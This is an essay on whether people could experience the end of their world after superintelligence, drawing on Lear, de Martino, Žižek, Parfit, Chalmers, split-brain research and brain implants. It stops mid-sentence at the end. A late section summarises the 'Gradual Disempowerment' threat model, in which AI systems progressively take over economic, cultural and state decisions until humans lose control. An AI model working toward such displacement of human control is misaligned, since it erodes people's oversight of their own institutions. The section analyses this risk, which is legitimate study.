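Lear rests much of his argument on one sentence Plenty Coups said as an old man. In the University of Notre Dame's interview *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear says that he doesn't know what Plenty Coups really meant, and that he was asking what the chief might have meant if he was trying to say something true. A simpler reading is that Plenty Coups was grieving and didn't want to talk about it. In Linderman's book, he goes on to say that there was little singing anywhere, and that Linderman had seen for himself what happened to the Crow. This seems to fit the simpler reading at least as well as it fits a loss of concepts.

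Hubert Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objected that Lear wavers between a way of life that has become impossible and one that has become unintelligible. Someone who loses the person he loves finds his old life impossible but still understands it and wants it back, whereas someone who falls out of love can no longer see what he found so lovable. Dreyfus argues that both of Lear's customers resemble the bereaved lover, since even the one living after restaurants have disappeared can long for the days of buffalo burgers. He says her old life would be unintelligible only if she became a vegetarian who couldn't conceive of wanting a buffalo burger.

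Lear (2009), in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman*, replied that the threat is to practical intelligibility, which people overlook because they frame the problem in theoretical terms. Plenty Coups, for example, could explain to Linderman what counting coups was, but he couldn't use the idea to decide what to do the next morning.

The same distinction shows why the third step of the dilemma is flawed. A survivor has to understand her old world to grasp what she has lost, but she doesn't have to be able to live by it. A historian can understand Spartan honour even though Sparta is gone. In the same way, a survivor can understand the practices that made up her world well enough to mourn them after they have disappeared.

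Dreyfus's vegetarian isn't unhappy. If a change left people unable to see why they had ever valued their old lives, they would not experience the end of those lives as a catastrophe, even if the prospect had appalled them beforehand. This is awkward for Žižek, because the catastrophe he describes requires survivors who have changed enough to lose their world but still want it back.

A defender of the dilemma could still answer that the Crow did not lose everything, since they kept their families and their practice of seeking guidance in dreams. Nancy Sherman, in *The Fate of a Warrior Culture*, points out that Lear reconstructs the story from a first-person point of view, both singular and collective, and a people that can still say "we" has presumably kept part of its world. This reply is fair. The Crow's history shows that people can live through the end of the practices that gave their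 lives a point, but not that anyone could live through the loss of every shared practice, including language.

### Radical hope

The Crow kept enough for Plenty Coups to build on. He had gone into the wilderness to seek a dream, as was the custom, and the dream he reported foretold that the Crow way of life would end, but that the Crow would survive in some form if they could listen like the chickadee, a bird that learns by watching others. Lear calls the resulting attitude radical hope, which is hope for a good that one doesn't yet have the concepts to understand. Plenty Coups hoped there would be some good way to live as a Crow, though he couldn't say what it would look like, whereas hoping that the buffalo would come back would have been ordinary hope.

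Plenty Coups led the Crow into farming, allied them with the United States against rival tribes, and encouraged the young to go to university so that white people could not use their knowledge to oppress the Crow. He also led delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep control of large territories. The Sioux chief Sitting Bull thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government at all. Lear declines to choose between the two men, while Taylor thinks Plenty Coups saw the situation more clearly. Taylor is less certain that the kind of hope Plenty Coups had can last without faith in something, such as God, history or human resilience.

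About a century after the Crow gave up their wars, Nina Sanders became the first Crow curator of an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago. The exhibition followed a year of struggle over how to design it and who should decide. At the celebration, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear took this as a revival of the concept of counting coups, in a form that Plenty Coups could not have imagined.

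The Crow could learn law and farming from Americans, fellow humans with roughly the same abilities. People displaced by superintelligence might be unable to learn what it knew, or to use that knowledge to regain anything they had lost. They could still have radical hope, which by definition doesn't depend on a plan, but they might have fewer reasons than the Crow to expect it to be fulfilled.

### The loss of presence

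The Italian anthropologist Ernesto de Martino thought the end of a world was a normal event. *Ernesto de Martino on Religion* (2012) quotes him calling it "ordinary administration in the cultural history of humanity". He thought the radical risk was the end of "the" world, by which he meant the actual experience that no world is possible any more. He was still working on the subject when he died in 1965, and his colleagues published his notes in 1977 as *The End of the World*.

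De Martino believed that everyone faces this risk, because people have to maintain their place in a familiar world and can fail to. He called having such a place "presence", adapting Heidegger's idea of Dasein. Zinn (2023), in *Ernesto de Martino y la actualidad de su pensamiento*, explains that presence can break down at hard moments, such as a bereavement, and that ritual helps to restore it. The ritual connects the sufferer's trouble to a myth in which the trouble is already over, and this shelters her from events until she can act again. De Martino studied funeral laments in southern Italy as one such ritual, and Zinn adds that mourners suffered more during the COVID-19 pandemic when they could not hold funerals.

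*Alien to This World* (D'Angelo, 2024) describes one of de Martino's cases, a young peasant from Bern admitted to hospital with a schizophrenic delusion that the world was ending. In the spring before his admission, he had dug up some shrubs. In the autumn his father dug up an oak and sold it, and the front door of the farm got a new shape and colour. Most people would hardly have noticed these changes, but to him they upset the order of the cosmos and his relations with the people around him. On de Martino's account, a normal world feels like mine because I can share it with others, and the young man had lost that shared background.

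Early twentieth-century psychiatrists writing in German used the term *Weltuntergangserlebnis*, or "end-of-the-world experience". *The man who lived at the end of history* (Guilhot, 2024) describes it as the main symptom of incipient schizophrenia in their work.

The young man experienced the end of the world although the world had not ended, so the feeling is poor evidence that a world has gone. People who reported it after superintelligence arrived might be ill, or right about their world, or both. His case also suggests how much of a person must remain to have such an experience. He could still feel terror, but he could no longer take part in a world with other people. If his presence had gone completely, he could hardly have told anyone about it.

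De Martino contrasted private breakdowns of this sort with cultural apocalypses, in which a community shares a story about the end. The early Christians expected a Kingdom to follow the end of the present world, and this gave them tasks in the meantime. He found similar stories in the prophetic movements of colonised peoples. The eschaton, the new beginning that the story promises, helps because it lets people treat the loss of their world as the loss of *a* world. De Martino thought that much of Western culture no longer had such a story. In a *Book Review* of the English translation, Evangelista (2024) summarises his point as being that capitalist civilisation can conceive of its own end only as the end of humankind.

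If this is right, how people experience the arrival of superintelligence will depend partly on the stories they already have. Kurzweil's followers believe history is heading toward a final transformation, so what feels like a collapse to others might feel like a birth to them. That counts against Žižek's "cannot but". But adopting a story just because it soothes is risky. According to Guilhot, as a young man de Martino took fascism for the civil religion he was looking for.

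### Before, during and after

People can experience an ending as it approaches, as it takes away part of their world, and when they look back on it. If an attack killed everyone within a second, people could experience only its approach, and only if they had expected something like it. If machines took over one human role after another, people could experience all three stages, perhaps over several decades, and might never agree on when their world had ended. Some of them would talk about it as Plenty Coups did, and their grandchildren might have little interest in the subject.

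Žižek's claim is best supported by people who still remember the old world but can no longer live in it. They can accurately say they lived through "the end of our world", provided their memory of it and their attachment to it survive the change. Plenty Coups lost the buffalo and the wars to reservation life, but he could still remember and miss both. A merger of minds might change the person who remembers. Someone who kept her memories but lost her old attachments would be like Dreyfus's vegetarian, and if no self remained after the merger, nobody would look back.

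## Would a person merged with machines still be a subject?

Plenty Coups could look back on the end of his world because he was still there to do it. Žižek has given two contradictory answers to whether anyone would still be there after a merger with machines. In 2019 he argued that people with wired brains might lose their whole inner life and still survive as the empty subject. In 2026 he told an audience in Munich that the empty subject is what such people would lose.

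### Žižek's two answers

The 2019 argument starts from his view that the subject is what results when a speaker fails to express herself. It has roughly five steps:

1. Feelings, memories and hopes belong to the person, and the empty subject isn't one more item among them.
2. In the Singularity, meaning here the shared awareness of linked minds, the person's inner life could be "drowned in the collective space", as Žižek puts it.
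3. The Singularity would also remove the ordinary human sense that something is missing, since thoughts would no longer have to pass through words.
4. Losing a loss doesn't restore what was missing. A woman who forgets that she ever had a brother has not got her brother back.
5. The subject is nothing but a loss of this kind. It therefore survives "as a pure $", without any of its former content.

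He expects this remnant to keep a slight distance from the collective thought and to suffer because of it. That is puzzling, because suffering is an experience, and the fifth step leaves the subject with no experiences.

Žižek also has to explain why the machine would not absorb the subject along with everything else. He suspects that a machine can record only what exists, and he illustrates this with E. L. Doctorow's novel *Billy Bathgate* and its film adaptation. The film disappointed him, but it made him imagine a much better novel behind it. When he read the actual novel, it wasn't the one he had imagined. The imagined novel doesn't exist, yet he judges both the real novel and the film against it. He thinks the unconscious exists in this merely virtual way, and that the subject belongs with it. The example isn't very convincing, because his thought of the better novel does exist, and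 a good enough scanner would presumably find it.

In his essay for The Philosophical Salon, Žižek uses Samuel Beckett's novel *The Unnamable* to imagine life for a subject who survived the merger with machines. Beckett's narrator talks endlessly and insists that none of the words are his own. He splits into two figures. Mahood lives in a jar and exists only while other people notice him. Worm is matter with hardly any mind, on which others try to impose a language. Žižek suggests that a subject in the Singularity would be both, drifting among shared thoughts like Mahood while being part of the machinery like Worm. Because she would know that she was also part of the machinery, she would never fully dissolve into the shared thoughts. She might be extremely lonely, even though she shared everything. But Žižek makes all this conditional on some minimal subject surviving, and elsewhere in the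 essay he already writes about a "subjectless Self".

By 2026 Žižek had settled on the view that a person merged with machines would no longer be a subject. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Subject*, a talk he gave in Munich on 22 May 2026, he holds that people who merely chat with an AI remain subjects, because they wonder what the machine really knows and treat it as a hidden master, which only a subject would do. Of full immersion in Neuralink, he says, "Only here does the subject disappear". What remains is a self made of what Lacan called sinthomes, which Žižek describes as an inconsistent collection of identifications, fantasies, memory traces and longings. He thinks people could go on functioning, with all their fears, without being subjects.

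This reverses Žižek's 2019 view that the feelings are lost and the empty subject survives. In 2026 he holds that the feelings survive but the empty subject doesn't. He doesn't say that he has changed his mind. He attributes to "some theorists of AI" the view that the wealth of inner life will be lost but the pure form of a subject may survive, and he calls his own position the contrary one. The view he rejects is very close to the last page of his own 2019 article. Both texts are about Neuralink, so the difference can't be explained by saying that they discuss different machines.

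He had even considered the new position in 2019, when he asked whether entering the Singularity would mean losing the unconscious, but he rejected it then. In Munich he takes it as an axiom that there is no unconscious without a subject, and he thinks full immersion leaves no subject.

### Which answer follows from his premises?

Žižek's later answer follows more directly. His 2025 article *A Hegelian Reading of the New Science of Consciousness* describes the subject as a lack and adds that if something filled the lack, "there would no longer be a subject". If I am a subject only because I fail to express myself, a device that let me succeed, or made expression unnecessary, would end my existence as a subject.

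In another short text for The Philosophical Salon, Žižek describes a milder case, in which the gap between a person and her title closes. When someone introduces him before a lecture as a world-renowned philosopher, he often wonders painfully whether he really is one. He then imagines a society without exams or titles, in which machines constantly measure everyone's performance and status depends only on the measurements. Nobody there could fall short of a title, because nobody would have one. Full immersion would similarly close the gap between what a person says about herself and what she is.

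The 2025 article also contains an argument that would support the earlier answer, drawn from Hegel's account of the Terror in the French Revolution. Under the old order, people who gave something up got something in exchange, such as honour, wealth or a place in heaven. People who died by the guillotine got nothing, and Hegel compared their deaths to chopping a head of cabbage. Žižek argues that someone who faces such a loss can discover that the power to negate everything, including every description of herself, had always been the core of her being. This resembles the loss of a loss. But Parisians who lost their property and safety in the Terror still had the language in which they failed to express themselves, and full immersion would presumably take that too.

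So on Žižek's premises, the subject should disappear under complete immersion but survive a partial link. In 2019 he gave good reasons to expect a partial link. He called a vast synchronous experience "a dangerous myth" and thought minds could be linked only through machines that read people's mental states. People connected this way would still have private experiences and would still fail to put them into words. The subject may therefore survive in his 2019 account only because the Singularity he describes there never fully happens.

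Merged people might also become a subject together. In the television series *Pluribus*, which Žižek discusses in Munich, a virus from space joins all but 13 immune people into one contented mind. The joined people sleep side by side in a sports hall and ignore each other because they have nothing to tell each other. Žižek still considers them human, because they don't know what the sender of the virus wants from them. He quotes the Slovenian philosopher Alenka Zupančič, who says we become subjects by wondering what somebody else wants. By that standard, merged humanity would be a subject as long as it met something it couldn't understand, such as a rival group of merged minds, but the billions of people in it would no longer be separate subjects.

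Both answers raise problems for the claim that people would experience the end of their world. In the 2019 account, there is a subject who could register the loss, but it has no feelings with which to do so. The bundle in the 2026 account has plenty of feelings, but it is unclear whether they would belong to anyone.

### Experience without a self

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks that experience doesn't need an owner. In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, he claims that "No such things as selves exist in the world" (Metzinger, 2005). In his view, there are organisms, and some have brains that build a model of the whole organism, including its bodily sensations, mood and current thoughts. The organism can't recognise this model as a model, so it mistakes the model's content for itself. Metzinger calls this inability transparency, because we look through the model as we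 look through a clean window.

Metzinger builds up consciousness in stages. At the lowest stage, which he calls "Selfless Snapshot Consciousness", a brain combines its information into one picture of the world at the present moment and can't tell that it is a picture. A creature with only this would experience a world but have no point of view. At the next stage, the brain also models the organism, which adds a border between self and everything else. Finally, it models how the self relates to the world. This gives the organism a first-person perspective, so it experiences itself as someone hearing a refrigerator or deciding to get some juice.

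If a merger destroyed only the self-model, experience would continue, but nobody could think "my world is ending", because "my" depends on the border between self and world. Žižek's bundle can't be in this condition, since it is full of longings and fears. When I'm afraid of falling, I am afraid that *I* will fall. A bundle with that fear probably contains at least one self-model, and perhaps several that don't fit together.

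This suggests that it is more useful to ask how many self-models linked brains contain. Two people joined by a cable might keep one each, share a single model that covered both bodies, or have none, and the number might change within hours.

Some people say they have been conscious without a self. New Books Network's *The Elephant and the Blind* describes a 2024 book in which Metzinger presents more than 500 reports of "pure awareness" from a study of meditators in 57 countries. According to a review, *The Quality of Consciousness*, the meditators answered an anonymous online survey about episodes without thoughts, emotions or a sense of self, and used words such as "luminous" and "empty". These reports don't sound catastrophic, but they come from meditators who chose to answer the survey and who had all regained a sense of self by then. Someone who expected never to regain it might dread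 the same state beforehand, whatever it was like to be in it.

The reports may also be less reliable than they seem. In 2009 Metzinger and the neuroscientist Olaf Blanke defined the minimal sense of self as the experience of being located somewhere in space and time. They thought that in some bodiless dreams, being located at a point without size was enough. This resembles Žižek's "vanishing point", except that a person experiences it. *Splendor and misery of self-models*, an interview (Metzinger, Limanowski and Millière, 2018), explains why Metzinger came to doubt that anyone can find this minimal self by looking inward. He compares the problem to checking whether a refrigerator light goes out when the door is closed. Whenever you open the door to check, the light is on. In the same way, looking for a self creates the sense that somebody is looking.

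Metzinger still thinks there may be an objective fact about whether the minimal self is present, and that science may discover it. But a person merged with machines would not settle the matter by reporting that she was still there or that she had gone.

### What matters in survival

Vinge ended his 1993 essay on the Singularity, which he described as the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, by considering what would happen to the self. He expected superhuman minds to communicate at variable speeds, some much faster than speech or writing. Pieces of an ego could then be copied and merged, and self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He wondered whether there might be rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection, so that parts with a fast link between them would belong to one mind and parts with a slow link to different minds. Whether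 two people were the same person would then be a matter of degree, and the answer could change if the connection between them became faster.

Vinge took comfort that much of what we value, such as knowledge, memory and thought, need never be lost. He didn't include the people whose memories they had been. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), probably the most influential modern book on personal identity, examines whether it matters that a person survives if their memories do.

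Parfit, a British philosopher, asks us to imagine that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body. Both patients wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both, because they are two people, and there is no reason why he should be one and not the other. So it seems that he is neither, and that he has ceased to exist. But if only one half had been transplanted successfully, most of us would say that he had survived, and it is strange to count a double success as a failure. Parfit concludes that identity isn't what matters in survival. What matters is that somebody will have the right connections of memory, intention and character to me now, and these connections come in degrees.

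He also imagines a physics exam in which he divides his mind for ten minutes, tries a different method in each half, and then reunites it to write out the better answer. Afterwards he would remember both attempts. This is much like Vinge's idea of an ego that splits and merges to suit the problem, and hardly anyone would regard it as a death.

The exam is an easy case because the two halves started out the same. When two different people fuse, some of their desires strengthen each other and others cancel out. Parfit thought that such fusions, like marriages, might be great successes or disasters. The number of people must matter too. Someone who merged with one like-minded friend could expect most of her character to last, but if she merged with a billion strangers, she could expect it to have almost no effect on the resulting person.

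### One neuron at a time

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers carefully defends Kurzweil's hope that a person would survive the change if it were gradual. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he imagines replacing one percent of a brain each month with circuits that do the same job, until nothing of the original is left after 100 months.

Suppose the patient is Ruth, a piano tuner. Over eight years and four months, tiny machines replace her roughly 86 billion neurons with artificial ones, at a rate of about 330 per second. Each artificial neuron receives the signals the old one would have received and passes on the same signals at the same moments, so the rest of her brain behaves as before and Ruth goes on tuning pianos.

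Chalmers considers three things that might happen to Ruth's experience. It might stop suddenly, but then a single neuron out of 86 billion would determine whether there was a subject at all. It might fade gradually. After four years, Ruth might then see a bright red scarf as dull pink and still sincerely insist that it was bright red, because the signals that produce her judgments have not changed. She would be attentive and reasonable but completely wrong about what she was experiencing, which Chalmers finds possible but hard to believe. Or her experience might stay the same, which he thinks is the most plausible outcome.

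He then argues that she is still Ruth. One month's replacements don't turn her into someone else, so each month's Ruth is the same person as the previous month's, and the last is the same person as the first. Arguments of this form are notoriously risky, since they also imply that a man who loses his hair one strand at a time never goes bald. The argument is somewhat stronger for Ruth, because her memory, character and conscious life haven't changed along the way. Chalmers wrote that he would be happy to upload himself gradually if the alternative was an increasingly slow biological body.

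Susan Schneider, an American philosopher, is much more cautious. One of her objections in *Artificial You* (2019) is that the story assumes parts that do exactly what neurons do. Neurons also respond to hormones and other chemicals, and nobody knows whether silicon could reproduce everything relevant to consciousness. She proposes testing this by replacing small parts of people's brains and asking them whether anything is missing. This could reveal a bad replacement, but if a part copied the signals perfectly, the patient would say she felt fine whether or not she did.

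Her other objection is that a pattern can be copied. Suppose the technicians keep a record of every part they install and use it to build a second Ruth. Both have the same pattern of memories and dispositions. Ruth can't be two people, so having her pattern can't be enough to be her. Schneider suggests that survival might also require a continuous path through space and time, which the original Ruth has and the copy lacks. She adds that most people who want to merge with machines hope to become much cleverer, which would also change the pattern. She therefore warns that people who merge with AI to survive might be ending their own lives.

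Parfit could answer that Ruth shouldn't mind very much if the copy is the one that carries on. But he and Schneider would agree that the copy has a point of view and can get toothache. "Same person" and "still a subject" are separate questions, and variations on the case give different combinations of answers:

| What happens to Ruth | Same person? | Does anyone experience it? | Is there an empty subject? |
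|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replacement over 100 months | Probably | Probably | Yes, she still struggles for words |
| Technicians build a second Ruth | The copy isn't her | Probably, in both | Yes, in both |
| The parts copy the signals but don't support experience | Her family and the courts would think so | No | Apparently yes |
| She joins a billion people in one perfectly shared mind | Probably not | Perhaps one experiencer for all of them | No, on Žižek's 2026 view |

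The Ruth without experience is awkward for Žižek. She would stumble through a declaration of love just as the old Ruth would have, and behave exactly like someone who wonders what other people want from her. In Munich he says that this kind of subject "involves no lived experience", so he has no obvious reason to deny that she is one. But then the survival of the empty subject wouldn't show whether anyone was there to feel the end of a world. Feeling it requires someone who has experiences, though not necessarily the same person who entered the machine.

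### Divided and joined brains

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy since the 1940s by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of roughly 200 million fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In the 1960s Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues began testing how this affected patients' minds. A patient looked at a dot in the middle of a screen while the experimenters flashed a picture to one side, too briefly for her eyes to move. Pictures on the left reach the right half of the brain, which usually can't speak, and pictures on the right reach the left half, which can. After a picture on the left, patients often said that they had seen nothing, yet picked out the matching object with their left hand.

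In a test from the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a teenage patient, P.S., a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left. Asked to choose matching cards, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The half of his brain that controlled speech had not seen the snow. When they asked him about the shovel, he explained without hesitation that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

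Sperry concluded that there were two streams of consciousness in one head. Pinto and colleagues tested two patients in *Split brain* (2017) and disagreed. Both patients could report that something had appeared anywhere on the screen, and where, by speaking or using either hand. But they couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto's group inferred that perception had divided while consciousness stayed whole. Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz objected that one half of the brain can pass hints to the other through head movements and other cues, and that each half has some control over both hands. With only two patients supporting Pinto's view and perhaps a dozen closely studied ones supporting Sperry's, researchers have not settled how many experiencers there are.

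Outside the laboratory, most split-brain patients cook, work and call themselves "I", and their families may notice little change. P.S. believed his explanation about the shovel and had no idea that he was making it up. Someone whose thoughts came partly from a network might explain all of them as her own just as fluently, which is a reason to be cautious about reports from merged people.

The surgery also suggests roughly how much connection one mind needs. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander and colleagues (2025) scanned people after complete and partial operations. About a centimetre of intact fibres at the back was enough to keep activity in the two halves of the brain coordinated. If Vinge is right that bandwidth separates self from others, the bandwidth needed for a single self may be well below what a healthy brain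 has, though that centimetre still contains many millions of fibres.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are the nearest thing to a natural merger. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay sensory signals. Susan Dominus, who spent time with them for *The New York Times Magazine* in 2011, reported that Krista liked ketchup but Tatiana didn't, and that Tatiana had tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. A 2017 Canadian documentary reported that each can see some of what the other sees and can move some of the other's limbs. The twins say they talk to each other in their heads.

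The twins still have different tastes and tempers, and they argue. Dominus often heard each girl say "I" but never heard either say "we". Once, when each was holding a sheet of paper, Krista announced that she had two pieces of paper. They also seem to need words, since they talk aloud all the time. They are only one pair, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from their family, journalists and film-makers, with few published experiments. But they seem to be two subjects who share some experiences, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that a direct link between brains must dissolve the people it connects.

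### What implants can do

The links engineers have built between brains carry much less than the Hogans' bridge. *BrainNet* (Jiang and colleagues, 2019) connected people in groups of three without surgery. Two of them watched a game like Tetris and decided whether a falling block should turn. Each answered by staring at one of two lights that flickered at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp detected which. The third person couldn't see where the block had to fit. A magnetic coil over the back of her head made her see a flash of light for "turn" and nothing for "don't turn". Five groups played 16 rounds each and got 81 percent right on average, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The link between brains was real, but it carried only one yes or no at a time, and the receiver had to interpret the flash as she would any ordinary signal.

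Implants inside the skull do far better, mostly in one direction, from brain to machine. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes a man whom motor neurone disease had made almost impossible to understand. With 256 electrodes in his brain, he tried to speak and a computer put his words on a screen with about 97 percent accuracy. Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes, and in January 2026 the company counted 21 people in its trials. The first of them has used it to play video games, browse the internet and move a cursor, according to a news report that Žižek quotes. None of these uses involves a second brain. The same news report describes plans for "high-volume production" and fully automated surgery in 2026.

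Musk had promised that brain implants would not read people's thoughts unless they willed it. In 2019, Žižek asked how Musk could know this, since people aren't aware of the activity in their neurons. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, tested four people with severe paralysis. Their system decoded sentences that the participants only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy, and it also picked up some silent counting that nobody had asked them to do. The researchers then kept the decoder off until the user thought of a password. Žižek was right that an implant can pick up what people don't mean to share, but engineers can partly prevent this.

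Žižek also considered the objection that experience depends on the whole body and its surroundings, so a machine couldn't pass it on by copying what happens in the brain. He replied that people can feel a limb they no longer have. *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (Flesher et al., 2021) gives him some support. A paralysed man controlled a robot arm through one set of electrodes, and a computer sent signals from the robot's fingers back into his brain through another. He felt the touches in his own hand, and his typical time for moving an object fell from about 21 seconds to 10. But he had lived for years in a body that could feel, so the experiment doesn't show that brain signals could give him a new kind of experience.

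It also fits William Benzon's objection, made on the blog New Savanna, that a neuron cannot tell a foreign signal from a local one. The brain has no port whose signals it could treat as somebody else's, he argues, so a touch on a robot's finger feels like a touch on one's own. A link rich enough to carry thoughts would involve millions of neurons, and Benzon admits he has no idea what that would be like.

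He is probably right about neurons, but a brain can work out where a signal came from without a label. You can't tickle yourself, and the usual explanation is that your brain predicts the effects of your own movements and dampens the sensation. A touch it didn't predict feels like someone else's. A linked brain might learn to sort thoughts the same way, by how well it had predicted them. Mistakes in this sorting can be frightening. Some people with schizophrenia experience their own thoughts as put into their heads by somebody else, and an adult who woke up with a million new connections might feel something similar until her brain adjusted.

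The Hogans never had to adjust, because their brains developed joined together. Vinge suggested in 1993 that a high-bandwidth link might work best if it was in place while the embryo's brain was forming, and proposed trying this with animals. Children linked from the start might find other people's sensations no stranger than the Hogans find each other's. They might well be subjects, and might quarrel with each other, but they would never have known the separate life whose end Žižek describes.

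## Could people stay human and still stop being subjects of their own lives?

A person who never has an implant could still lose control of her life if machines made most of the decisions that shape it. She would still be a subject in two senses, because she would have private experiences and struggle to put them into words, but she would no longer be the author of her life. This could happen under benevolent machine rule or as machines slowly displace people, and it wouldn't require any machine to seize power.

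### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these systems also need human labour and thought to work, which keeps them roughly in line with what people want even when nobody is steering. This is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people. If machines supplied the labour and thought, that need would fade, and votes and purchases would probably lose much of their force as well.

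In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. A woman can buy coffee because growers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because somebody wants her work. If a machine did her job better and more cheaply, she would have to live on investments or state payments, and businesses might have less reason to make what she wants. Firms that insisted on human decisions would lose customers to faster firms. People would also spend less on training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would increase the need for machines.

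Culture has depended on people too, because ideas need someone to hold them and pass them on. This roughly limits how much harm an idea can do, since a sect that told its members to stop eating would soon die out. The limit would disappear if machines could write, spread and refine ideas among themselves.

States need citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical argument that this dependence pushed states to educate people and give them political rights. They compare a future state that lived off the profits of AI with today's "rentier states", which live off oil and can therefore act more independently of their citizens. A government that didn't need human soldiers also wouldn't have to worry that they might refuse to fire on a crowd.

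Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people might be richer than ever while machines made a growing share of the decisions. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant. They compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, some of whose cultures are more productive than ever but still marginal within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, machines would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities.

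### Would people let it happen?

New technology has usually made people better off, and workers who lost one job to a machine have generally found another. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person has to decide what to calculate, whereas AI could do both. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down the arguments speakers make about AI risk, finds that some expect AI to replace workers, while others expect it to fill shortages in ageing societies and leave complex work under human review. Current evidence fits either view. The AI company Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote over 90 percent of its code in September, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), but people may still have decided what the code was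 for.

Keeping people in the process might not help much. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with machines alone. If the human members mostly approved whatever the assistant proposed, and the teams still outperformed everyone else, important work could drift away from human values even with people signing off on all of it.

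One would expect people to notice this and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies could use their growing profits to influence both lawmakers and public opinion, and that a country that held back would fall behind its rivals. This shows that resistance would be hard, but not that it would fail. Many countries banned child labour although their competitors still used it. (Kulveit and colleagues could point out that those countries also had a growing need for educated adults.)

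If the state replaced lost wages by taxing the machines and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them, which would move the problem from the economy to politics. Owning shares might not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed comfortable for generations, though, so the example is much better evidence of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment.

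*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The criticism is fair for the later stages, since a society with badly decayed institutions might be unable to keep its chip factories running. It applies less to the comfortable version, in which everything works.

Perhaps the best objection is that capable, obedient AI systems would also help people see what was happening and resist it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. But someone who needs a delegate to follow the argument can't easily tell whether the delegate is arguing well. So the mechanism is plausible, though nobody has shown how fast it would work or that it would run to completion.

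### Intelligence without consciousness

Yuval Noah Harari explains why the need for people might fade. Žižek quotes his warning that humans could lose their value "because intelligence is decoupling from consciousness". Until recently, anyone who wanted a diagnosis had to consult a doctor, who could feel boredom and pain as well as recognise a rash. Hospitals and armies wanted intelligence and could get it only from conscious beings, but machines may now supply it without consciousness.

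"Value" here can mean market value or moral value. A taxi driver who loses his job to a self-driving car loses his market value, but his pain matters as much as it did before. Harari's warning is convincing only about market value. Losing that would still be serious because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, institutions may have looked after people partly for what they could do.

Harari also assumes that the machines feel nothing, which nobody has established. If they turned out to be conscious, intelligence would not have separated from consciousness, but the machines would still put taxi drivers out of work.

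Harari worries that democracy is threatened by useful devices that make no allowance for free will. He doubts that philosophical arguments pose the same threat, since scientists have written hundreds of pages against free will and gone on supporting liberal politics. Liberal societies have let people choose their own spouses and governments because nobody else knew them better. If a machine knew them better than they knew themselves, Harari thinks, it would be foolish to leave those choices to them, and elections would become obsolete.

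### Unfreedom that feels like freedom

Žižek accepts much of this and asks what it would feel like. He compares digital surveillance with the ideal state of the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, in which citizens carry identity cards with their pictures and the police know fairly well where everyone is at every hour. Hegel mocked the plan because each citizen would need at least half a dozen others to watch him, and they would need watching too. Computers have removed that difficulty, and Žižek thinks they have also changed the experience. Fichte's citizens would have known that the police were restricting them, but a person browsing the internet feels free while companies record what she does and steer her.

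He concludes that the most dangerous threat to freedom arises when "our non-freedom itself is experienced as freedom". In his examples from ordinary politics, people who lose public healthcare are told they can now choose their own provider, and people who lose permanent jobs are told they can reinvent themselves.

These examples don't fit Žižek's conclusion very well, since plenty of people in both situations are angry about them. He adds that constantly having to make choices about things people aren't qualified to judge causes unbearable anxiety. Machine guidance fits better, because it would take that anxiety away. Someone who no longer has to compare 40 insurance plans may well feel freer than before.

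If so, people could stop directing their own lives and never experience this as a loss. We usually find out that we lack control when we want something and can't get it. Under a system that anticipated what people wanted, or gradually changed it, that might never happen. Plenty Coups knew what the Crow had lost because he could remember a time before the reservation. People who lost their influence over 40 years, while their health and income improved, might have no similar break to look back on, and their children would have nothing to compare their own lives with.

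This applies only to comfortable disempowerment, since nobody could overlook hunger. It doesn't strictly contradict Žižek's "cannot but be experienced as catastrophic," because that sentence is about the shared awareness of linked minds. But it means his claim can't extend to machine rule in general.

### Three tests of authorship

Suppose Denise, a school cook in Leeds with high blood pressure and modest savings, uses three AI systems. One adjusts her medicines, another invests her money, and the third fills in her ballot from a record of everything she has cared or complained about. Žižek notes that such systems need only be better than people on average, not infallible, and these are better. Her blood pressure falls and her savings grow. She once voted for a man who later closed her school, and the system's ballots match her considered opinions better than her own votes did.

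Whether she is still the author of her life depends on at least three things:

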